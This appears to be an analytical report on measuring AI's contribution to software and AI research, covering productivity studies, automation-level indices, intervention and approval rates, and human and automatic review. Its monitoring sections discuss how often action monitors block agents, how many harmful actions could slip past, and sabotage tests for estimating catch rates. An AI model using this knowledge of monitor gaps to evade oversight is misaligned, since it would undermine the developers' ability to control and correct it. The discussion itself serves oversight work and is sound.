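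To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using an AI tool. According to the usage logs, people started at different times and 113 never started, so the researchers could remove changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a programmer's output by 1.46x at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came immediately, and the rest grew with use. The part that grew with use is less certain, because productive programmers also build up AI use faster.

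The estimated effect depends a good deal on the method. Treating adoption as a single step, with the same monthly controls, gives an average gain of 1.22x. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither is clearly different from no effect. He and colleagues think those two methods understate a gain that grows over time. The estimated gains may also be too low because about a third of the supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

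The programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code per programmer rose about 20x between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests rose only 1.7x. Using AI spending alone as a measure would have greatly overestimated the change in output.

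The evidence on quality is mixed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues describe it as steady. If those rates apply to the monthly averages, merged pull requests rose 1.95x while unmerged ones rose from about 2 per programmer to nearly 7. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Bug fixes rose 2.6x, more than new features at 2.1x, but it is unclear from the data whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. Programmers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

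The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1x, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5x. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A merge rate of 85% is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it would have been when people read most of the code.

AI companies also show signs of less thorough code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, but they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on pull requests of all types. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor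 removed this gap.

He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company had no cap on AI spending, many new code repositories and a strong push from management. The gain from adopting AI was only 12% in repositories created before 2022 (statistically indistinguishable from zero), compared with 44% in newer ones. But this upper bound may not hold for a frontier developer, which could have the same advantages and better internal models.

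### Much more code, slightly more software

Pull requests are several steps away from software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 programmers through those steps, using public GitHub records and Microsoft's data on AI use. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could have included many people who used AI privately.

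The table shows how much output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, interactive agents edit code while the programmer supervises, and autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request. The last column gives the sum of the percentage gains as a multiple of the original output.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools |
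|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3x |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9x |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5x |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3x |

Comparing the headline figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, slightly exaggerates the gap, because the commits include work by autonomous agents and the releases don't. Excluding that work, commits still rose by about 140%.

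The release figure is also the least reliable in the table. It covers only programmers who had released something shortly before they adopted the tool. The gain was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for Codex and GitHub's interactive agent. A release can contain one small fix or ten new features, so counting releases wouldn't show whether they got bigger.

People may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at programmers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. These programmers were still making 23% more commits 21 to 30 weeks later. Timing could therefore explain part of the AI effect, but probably not most of it.

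They explain the shrinking gains with the same kind of CES formula that economists use for compute and labour. At each stage, people have to combine material from the previous stage with their own effort:

gain at this stage = [θ × (gain at previous stage)^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the material it receives, and σ measures how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A 3.28x gain in lines of code then becomes 1.54x in files, 1.30x in commits and, three stages later, 1.09x in releases. The observed gain in releases was 1.10x.

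With these values, even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59%. Interactive agents raised it by 187%, presumably because they also do some of the work after the code is written. So the bottleneck moves as the tools improve, and estimates from autocomplete can't set a limit for agents. The model is also very simple, since it assumes every stage has the same θ and σ. This σ describes code and human effort, so it doesn't settle the dispute over compute and labour in AI research.

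Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new apps didn't rise on Google Play or the Chrome Web Store either.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are mostly not reaching users, but this share is weaker evidence than it looks. The share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number of these apps still grew if launches rose by more than half. The flat totals could also reflect people's limited time rather than bad software. App stores don't cover the internal software that AI companies write for their own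 research.

AI's share of code can also be much larger than the increase in programmers' output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

Some of these gaps may shrink as companies reorganise. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says that current workflows predate AI and that companies should move staff to the late stages of development, where work now piles up.

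### What carries over to AI research

In AI research, the closest equivalent of a release is a new method adopted in a main training run. A developer that counts these methods should also measure their quality, as DORA does for releases. Suppose a team adopts 10 methods in a quarter and later removes one because it doesn't help. With agents, it adopts 20 and removes 8. The number adopted has doubled, but the number kept has risen only from 9 to 12.

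The quality check has to stay the same while the tools change. If AI takes over reviewing experiments, a steady approval rate will be weak evidence of quality, as the merge rate was in He's study. Experts could instead re-examine a random sample of results each quarter against a fixed standard.

Team-level trends should also be more reliable than individual scores. A researcher who spends a month making the computing cluster more reliable may run no experiments but speed up everyone else's. Keeping the figures out of pay and promotion decisions matters at least as much as in software, because a researcher whose bonus depended on successful experiments would have good reason to test only ideas that were likely to work.

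Other lessons carry over less well because research results are so uncertain. A low failure rate is usually good in software, but a research team whose ideas nearly always work is probably not trying anything ambitious. A failed experiment can also be valuable if it stops the company from wasting a large training run.

A few ideas may also account for most of the progress. Suppose a team adds ten new methods to a model. Nine improve efficiency by 1% each and one improves it by 30%, for a combined gain of about 42%. Without the best one, the team would still have adopted nine methods, but the gain would be only about 9%. Counting adopted methods would miss almost all of that difference, so a developer should also record how much each method helped.

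Rare successes also make trends noisy. A team that finds two major improvements a year on average will find four or more in about one year out of seven by chance. A developer that doubled its major improvements in the year it introduced agents would therefore have only weak evidence that the agents were responsible.

In one respect, though, AI research is easier to measure than most software. An app needs people to find it and use it, whereas a better training method can improve the next model's test results directly. So the flat app-store figures don't mean that extra AI research will also be wasted.

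## Rating how much of the research work AI leads

A developer can measure how much of its research people still do by splitting the work into tasks and rating AI's part in each one, which is how economists usually track automation in other jobs. Counts of experiments or adopted methods don't show this. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of research tasks with a scale for these ratings. OpenAI has since used the list and Anthropic has used the scale, in very different ways.

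### Epoch AI's tasks and levels

Each of the six phases on the list contains groups of tasks. The *run* phase, for example, has one group for monitoring training and test runs, one for keeping large clusters working, and one for keeping the service that customers use stable. The first group includes catching problems during a run.

Epoch AI drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. Epoch listed two parts of a task separately when AI seemed likely to automate them at very different times. It also gave more detail on tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training method, because people seem to disagree about those. It did not sort tasks by stage of training, partly because writing experiment code would have appeared under every stage.

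The table paraphrases the six levels. The examples are invented and all concern the same job, finding out why a model's errors suddenly increased during an overnight training run.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | AI contributes nothing | A researcher reads the logs and finds the cause herself |
| 1. Marginal | AI is handy now and then, but the work and who does it stay the same | She asks a model what an error message means |
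| 2. Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script to plot the logs, and she does the rest |
| 3. Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | She tells an agent to test three possible causes, then decides what the results mean |
| 4. Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks an agent to find and fix the cause, corrects one wrong turn and approves the fix |
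| 5. Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the problem, fixes it and restarts the run before she wakes up |

Epoch AI rated every task on its list based on its own impression of what current AI could do. It calls these ratings "quite subjective" and suggests that developers could do better with internal benchmarks. Even with better ratings to extrapolate from, forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must automate before research speeds up dramatically, and nobody knows that yet.

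The levels are also hard to interpret because they combine how much of the work AI does with how closely people supervise it. If an agent writes nearly all of a program but the company requires a person to direct each step, the agent is at level 3. If the company drops that requirement, the same agent doing the same work moves to level 4. A rising level can therefore mean that AI has improved, that people trust it more, or that they have become less careful.

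### How Anthropic builds its index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. Anthropic built it in five steps:

1. For each week of July 2026, it sampled 20% of its staff.
2. A Claude agent went through records of their work and extracted about 15,000 tasks. The records included Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint.
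3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 "nodes", or kinds of work, with an average of about 28 tasks each.
4. It froze this set of nodes, so that it could rate the same basket of work in different months.
5. A research agent and a separate judge model rated the work on the scale from 0 to 5.

In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which is consistent with less than 1% in February.

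The roughly 90% of the work that Claude is said to collaborate on includes the 26% it is said to lead, as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) makes clear. Level 3 alone therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the work, and levels 0 to 2 for less than a tenth. Some news reports treated the two figures as separate amounts, saying that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also" collaborates on about 90%.

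This helps explain how Claude could write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but lead only 26% of its research work in August. Much of the code presumably came from level 3 work, in which Claude writes large pieces and a person decides what to ask for next. The index also covers work that involves no code.

The absence of level 5 work depends partly on the definition. Epoch AI's wording allows a little human involvement, but Mint describes Anthropic's level 5 as having no human in the loop while the AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. If an agent needs a person only for a two-minute approval, its work could be level 5 under Epoch AI's wording but only level 4 under Anthropic's.

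### How reliable the ratings are

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It addresses this mainly by comparing the model's ratings with those of staff. The model and staff gave exactly the same rating 59% of the time, while pairs of staff agreed only 35% of the time. Ratings were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

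The model's 59% match with staff ratings is better than it looks because disagreement among staff limits how high the match can be. If two employees rate each task, the model can match both when they agree but only one when they disagree. If they agree on 35% of tasks, no model could match more than 67.5% of their ratings.

But this doesn't mean that the model rates more accurately than people. If one employee rates a task 3 and another rates it 4, a model that rates it 3 matches half of the staff ratings, even though the two employees disagree. The model may just be good at picking the most common rating. The low agreement among staff is more worrying, because two people choosing at random among levels 2, 3 and 4 would agree 33% of the time. Either the levels are vague or staff know very different things about how a task was done.

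The 97% is limited evidence of accuracy because it counts ratings within one level as agreement. A model that rated every task 3 would agree with every staff rating from 2 to 4. An error of one level can also change the headline figure, which depends on the line between 3 and 4.

Suppose the model wrongly rates one in ten level 3 tasks as level 4, and one in ten level 4 tasks as level 3. If 90% of the work is at these two levels, a reported 26% at level 4 would correspond to a true share of about 21%. The errors don't cancel out, because there is more level 3 work than level 4 work to misjudge.

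The February share of less than 1% puts some limit on how common this error was then. If half of the work had already been at level 3, mistaking a tenth of that half for level 4 would have produced a share of at least 5%. Errors could still be more common now if more tasks are close to the line between the two levels. Staff may also leave clearer records of what agents do than they did in February, which would make Claude's part easier to find.

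Other attempts to replace human judges have done worse. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. That grader judged the quality of finished work, though, and it may be easier to work out from records who did the work.

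Anthropic could test the most important distinction, between ratings of 3 and 4, by having several people rate a random sample of tasks near that line, with access to the agent's full logs. The raters should include the people who did the work as well as others who didn't. Anthropic should also re-rate earlier months whenever it changes the judge model, because a model that gives higher ratings would otherwise make automation appear to have increased.

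### Why the share can jump

Even with perfect ratings, the share of tasks at level 4 could rise quickly while AI improves steadily. For example, AI's part in different tasks might form a bell curve on a finer scale, and the whole curve might move up at a constant pace. If 1% of tasks were above the cut-off for level 4 in February and 26% in August, 85% would be above it the following February and nearly all six months later. The share would rise by 25 points, then 59, then 15, although AI's part in the work grew by the same amount each time.

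So the rise to 26% isn't by itself evidence that automation is accelerating. If the share keeps climbing for a year and then levels off, that won't be evidence of a slowdown either. The bell curve is an assumption, but any large group of tasks close to the line would produce a similar jump.

The average level would show a smaller change. Suppose that in February 1% of the work was at level 4, 60% at level 3 and 39% at level 2, and that in August, in line with the published figures, 26% was at level 4, 65% at level 3 and 9% at level 2. The share at level 4 has grown 26-fold, but the average level has risen by only about a fifth, from 2.62 to 3.17. The average also has a weakness, because it treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. Publishing the share at every level for each month would let readers make either calculation.

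Level 4 is still worth watching because a person who only has to state the goal and approve the result can run several tasks at once, which is hard to do while directing each step. If researchers use their agents this way, which the index doesn't measure, crossing into level 4 matters more than other changes of the same size.

### The frozen basket and its weights

Researchers shift towards whatever AI makes easy, so the share of work that AI leads could rise even if its role in every task stayed the same. Freezing the basket keeps this shift from raising the index, which then rises only when AI's rated part in some kind of work grows. Statisticians similarly track consumer prices with a fixed list of goods.

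The date of the basket still affects the result. Suppose a team used to complete 10 coding tasks and 10 planning tasks each week, and now completes 40 and 10 because it has good agents. If AI leads all of the coding and none of the planning, its share is 50% with the old basket and 80% with the new one. Anthropic's basket comes from July 2026, when staff had probably already expanded the work that Claude does well. A basket from February might have given less than 26% in August, at least if tasks count equally.

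A fixed basket also goes out of date quickly in this field. Suppose that by next summer half of Anthropic's research work consists of new tasks, such as coordinating hundreds of agents, and AI leads none of them. If AI leads 80% of the July 2026 basket, the index would be 80%, but AI would lead only 40% of all current work. The index could also understate AI's share if most new tasks are ones that staff invented for agents to do.

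Statistical agencies deal with this in consumer price indices by updating the basket and calculating the index with both the old and new baskets for an overlapping period. Anthropic could do the same each year, and the gap between the two versions would show how much the work had changed.

The weights matter as much as the choice of tasks. Suppose a team does three kinds of work in a month:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours | Level |
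|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed test runs | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| Interpreting results | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| Choosing research directions | 5 | 50 | 2 |

AI leads 33% of the work if each kind of work counts equally, 78% if each task does, and 40% if each hour does. None of these weights reflects importance. One decision about research direction can determine whether the other 250 tasks were worth doing, and a wrong decision could waste far more compute than a failed test run.

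Weighting by importance would be better in principle, but somebody would have to judge the importance, and a company might not know which decisions were important until it had finished the next model. A simpler option is to report the levels separately for each of Epoch AI's six phases. If the share at level 4 were 40% in *build* and *run* but zero in *decide*, readers could see that people still chose what to work on.

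Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such measurements. According to Campbell, the company believes other developers could reproduce its approach and third parties could validate the results. It also plans to give embedded outside evaluators enough access to monitor the index. Such checks would help with biased or careless ratings, but outsiders would still need to agree on a basket and weights before comparing two companies.

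### Why a level doesn't give the speed

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures make a speedup more plausible, but the levels describe who does the work, not how long it takes. An agent might spend two days leading a task that a person could finish in one, which would save the person a day of work but delay the result. Conversely, a model that answers one question at level 1 might save a researcher a week of searching for a bug.

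A rough calculation shows that the August figures do little to limit the possible speedup. It assumes that 26% of the old working time is at level 4, 65% at level 3 and 9% below level 3, with no speedup on that 9%. The table uses Amdahl's law to calculate the speed of researchers, then converts it to M, assuming fixed compute, equal weights for labour and compute, and an elasticity of 1.

| Speedup at level 3 | Speedup at level 4 | Speed of researchers | M |
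|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.1 |
| 2x | 5x | 2.1x | 1.5 |
| 4x | 10x | 3.6x | 1.9 |

The speedup at level 3 has a large effect because most of the work is at that level. In the second row, without any speedup at level 3, researchers would be only about 1.3 times as fast as before, even with level 4 work going five times as fast. Tracking only the share of work at level 4 would miss most of the gain.

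Anthropic's own figures from the spring also suggest that the share of work AI leads can differ greatly from how much it speeds up research. In March, when Claude led only about 1% of the work, research staff reported a median gain in output of about 4x. They very likely overestimated the gain, but Claude could also already speed up a lot of work without leading it. Either way, a 26-fold increase in the share at level 4 can't mean anything close to a 26-fold change in speed.

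In August, the month of the 26% figure, Anthropic said in its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That estimate would fit any row of the table if the company meant M, but only the first row if it meant the speed of its researchers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3x to 3x, as thezvi reports. This range is too wide to tell whether the speedup began before or after the rise in level 4 work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat. He added that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most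 important contributions to model training on its own.

To connect levels with speed, a developer could record how long a sample of tasks took at each level, including the time people spent giving instructions and checking results, and compare those times with the times for similar tasks done at lower levels. The comparison would be imperfect, because researchers give agents the tasks that best suit agents, but it would replace the invented speedups in the table with measured ones.

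### OpenAI's token classification

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch AI's phases but didn't rate how much of each task the agents did. High-level planning remained what OpenAI calls a "minimal fraction" of the tokens the agents wrote.

This token share can't establish that people still do nearly all of the planning, because planning takes few tokens. Suppose an agent uses 2,000 tokens to decide what to build and 500,000 to write the code. Even if agents made every decision and wrote all of the code, planning would account for only 0.4% of their tokens.

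OpenAI's classification doesn't include human work, so it can't distinguish an agent that helps with a plan from one that leads it. Anthropic's index can, because it tries to cover the whole task, including the part people do. The advantage of OpenAI's method is that it covers most agent use directly, without reconstructing who did what from Slack messages.

Agents also make small decisions during other work. For example, an agent might try three designs while writing a program and keep the fastest. That is a design choice, but a classifier may well label all of the agent's tokens as code. The boundary between planning and building therefore depends partly on the classifier.

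There is better evidence that people still make the large decisions. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its researchers also credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models. OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September, and describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That would be level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how closely people direct it.

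The growth of planning tokens would be more informative than their share. If they grew 10-fold while all agent tokens grew 20-fold, planning's share would halve even though agents were doing far more planning. OpenAI could also sample decisions, such as which experiments received the most compute in a given month, and rate the agents' part in each from 0 to 5. A few dozen decisions would be enough to start, and people could check every rating.

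## Measuring autonomy and human review

Epoch AI's levels combine how much of a task AI does with how closely people supervise it. Developers can also measure supervision separately, mostly from logs they already keep.

| Measure | Definition | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Share of agent tasks in which a person had to step in at least once | Logs of agent sessions, including what people typed after the first request |
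| Uninterrupted run length | Time from when an agent starts working to when it stops | Timestamps in the same logs |
| Automatic approval | Share of actions that run without a person approving them first | The agent's permission settings and approval records |
| Review coverage | Share of AI-written changes that a person read | The code review system, plus labels for AI-written code |
| Review load | Reviewer hours per unit of agent output, such as 1,000 lines or 100 agent-hours | Time records, plus agent logs |

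Review coverage is harder to log than the first three, because a review system records that someone approved a change but not whether they read it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, counting only reviews with a written comment would cut measured coverage by about two thirds.

### How often people step in

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' coding-agent sessions from January to July 2026. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

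The success rate for these long tasks is more than double the rate at which agents succeed alone. For example, if agents succeed at 50 of 100 tasks and people step in on 28 of those 50, the success rate is 50%, but agents succeed alone on only 22% of tasks. A one-word answer also counts the same as an hour of debugging in the intervention rate, so a developer should also record how many minutes people spend helping.

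OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably more open-ended than tasks like fixing a script until its tests pass. For example, if agents succeed at 420 of 600 tasks with a clear outcome, the reported success rate is 70%. If they succeed half as often at another 400 tasks with uncertain outcomes, the rate for all 1,000 is 56%. The chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This reduces noise, but it may remove the longest tasks from the early months, when few researchers delegated them.

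Among Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Over the same months, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Success probably wouldn't have risen if staff had merely paid less attention, so the two trends together are better evidence of improvement than either alone. But Claude itself rated each session's difficulty and success. And if staff had split the same work into sessions 40% shorter, interventions per session would have fallen about as much with no change in supervision.

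A developer also has to decide whether answering an agent's question counts as an intervention. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. If answers count, a developer could lower its intervention rate by training agents to guess instead of asking, even if they often guessed wrong.

People sometimes interrupt an AI for reasons other than to correct it. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 19%, the person already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

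### How long agents work before stopping

Anthropic measures run length from when Claude starts working on a request until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so the growth came from a very small share of runs.

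The longest runs grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic therefore thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. After mid-January, the longest runs got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. If so, run length can rise or fall without any change in the model.

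A better agent may have shorter runs. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute run to 18 minutes if the model spent the whole time generating text. Subagents that work in parallel also shorten runs, and a stuck process lengthens them. Run length is also not comparable with METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time.

These data cover all interactive use of Claude Code, so they describe programmers in general more than AI researchers. They also exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) calls a substantial share of activity. For a developer running thousands of background agents, this measure may well miss the longest runs.

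Another way to measure autonomy is to record who makes the decisions. In that later study, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A faster model wouldn't affect these shares, but they depend on which decisions the classifier counts as meaningful.

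### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of actions approved automatically could be much higher than the share of sessions. For example, if automatically approved sessions contain 100 actions each and the others contain 10, then 40% of sessions account for 87% of actions.

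Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one request and the work that follows it. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder is more sceptical, pointing out that these users give Claude more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

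The logs don't show whether people review Claude's work more closely when they approve each action or when they let it run and interrupt as needed. Claude takes about 10 actions per request, so someone who approves every action makes about 10 checks per turn, while the average experienced user interrupts about one turn in 11. But approving can become a reflex, and the logs don't record the times when someone watched closely and saw no reason to interrupt.

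### What automatic monitoring can show

People can't read everything agents do at the largest developers, so most of the checking has to be automatic. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents all worked around the clock, 1,000 people reading for eight hours a day would have 40 seconds to review each hour of an agent's work.

In August, a monitor checked every action by agents on Anthropic's main internal platform before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, as The Business Times also reports, which comes to at least 21,000 that month. A second system examines transcripts afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers.

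Complete coverage means that every action on the platform went through the monitor. The monitor can still miss harmful actions, and the measure excludes agents running elsewhere.

If an agent has to wait for approval, a slow monitor delays its work. If the check happens after the agent acts, the delay determines how much more the agent can do before anyone notices. At one decision every 80 seconds, the average rate implied by Anthropic's August figures, an agent would make 45 more decisions during a one-hour delay. For these later checks, a developer should publish the longest delays as well as the typical one.

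The low block rate shows that the monitor rarely blocks harmless actions, since even if every block was a mistake, there was only one per 47,000 decisions. But it is weak evidence of how many harmful actions got through. If all 21,000 blocks were correct, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would have missed about 2,300, and one that catches only 10% would have missed about 190,000.

A developer can estimate the catch rate by instructing a model to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its systems and counting how many attempts the monitor detects. Chan and colleagues include this test in their list of metrics but warn that a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

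The number of cases sent to people is hard to interpret because it may be the number that staff have time to read. If serious problems doubled, the company could set a higher bar for escalation and still escalate 50 cases a week. Staff could check for this by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that nobody escalated. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were serious, which would still allow for up to 1,000 serious cases a week.

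### Better agents or less attention

A developer's intervention rate could fall from 60% to 30% because its agents need less help, because its staff have stopped checking the agents' work, or because staff have become better at giving instructions. In Anthropic's later study, each request from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about 5 for a novice.

To help separate these explanations, a developer can check how the work turned out. Chan and colleagues propose taking random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, data analyses and logs of how agents monitored a training run. For each item, the developer would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with that review, and what defects people found, when they found them and how severe they were. The developer could then compare defect rates for work that received the same level of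 review.

The table gives an invented example, counting only defects that got past review.

| Level of human review | Share of changes, January | Defect rate, January | Share of changes, July | Defect rate, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 2% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Light | 20% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| All changes | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 4.0% |

The defect rate fell at both levels of review, which suggests that the agents improved. If the company had kept January's mix of reviews, its overall defect rate would have fallen to 2.2%. Instead, it rose to 4.0% because most changes now received only light review. If the number of changes tripled from 1,000 to 3,000, defects would rise from 28 to nearly 120.

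This comparison assumes that each level of review covers similar changes in both months. If a developer reviewed all its risky code thoroughly and then moved the less risky part to light review, both defect rates could rise even if the agents were no worse. Randomly assigning some low-risk changes to each level would avoid this. The developer should also give every month's work the same time for defects to surface, or the most recent work will seem to have fewer defects than it does. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers may reasonably disagree about whether an analysis is wrong.

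Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether their attention had fallen. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify the activity on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for directing agents, reviewing their output and debugging it. If interventions halved while review time stayed at ten minutes per change, better agents would be the more likely explanation, but if review time also fell to three minutes, reduced attention would be at least as plausible. The software would raise privacy concerns and couldn't measure how hard someone is concentrating.

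Some changes in the ratios come from company policy. A permission list sets out which actions agents may take and what human approval each one needs. Suppose a company lets agents launch experiments of up to 100 chip-hours without approval, then raises the limit to 1,000. The share of actions that people approve will fall immediately, although neither the agents nor the staff have changed. A dated list would explain the drop and show that an agent can now waste ten times as much compute without approval. The developer would still need logs to find out how often agents used the new permission.

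### Review as the new bottleneck

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, much as Amdahl's law would predict once writing code gets faster. A developer can measure this by recording how long finished changes wait for a reviewer. If a company produces 100 changes a day and its reviewers can handle 90, then after 20 working days 200 changes will be waiting, and a new one will wait more than two days.

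The company could get rid of the queue by reading each change less carefully. Waiting times would fall and research would seem to speed up, so a developer should publish the review time per change alongside the waiting time.

A company could use AI for more of its code review, but an AI reviewer may overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. The company could test for this by inserting known defects into a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewer finds.

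Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction of the work, but 100 of them do what would now take 10,000 or even 100,000. At the lower figure, each person would be responsible for the work of 100. If checking work takes 5% as long as doing it, a full-time reviewer could check the work of only 20. People would have to review at least five times as fast or leave most of the checking to AI. If they left it to AI, the share of errors that AI reviewers catch would matter more than the number of changes a person had read.

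## Estimating the speedup from surveys, trials and timed tasks

Records of human supervision don't show how much longer the research would have taken without AI. To estimate that directly, a developer can survey its researchers, withhold AI at random from some of the work, or time a standard task. A survey measures what researchers believe about working without AI, which they no longer do. A trial measures the actual difference AI makes, but only for the people and tasks in it. A timed task measures what a model can do on one well-defined problem.

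### What researchers report

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. About half of them joined the survey through a general post on Slack, so people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part. The survey also wasn't anonymous, and the respondents were rating their employer's product.

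Anthropic also asked staff how Claude had changed the time they spent on each kind of work and the amount they produced. For almost every kind, time fell and output rose by more. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10 hours a week fixing 10 bugs and now spends 9 hours fixing 15. She could truthfully report that she spends 10% less time on debugging, that she fixes 50% more bugs, or that she fixes them 1.67 times as fast. If the five extra bugs are minor and each fix is worth a fifth of an ordinary one, the total value of her fixes has risen by only 10%.

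Respondents said 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory projects. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, that is about 16% of everything they did. If this extra work counted fully towards the 50% gain but was worth nothing, the gain in value would be about 26%. If it was worth half as much as their other work, the gain would be about 38%.

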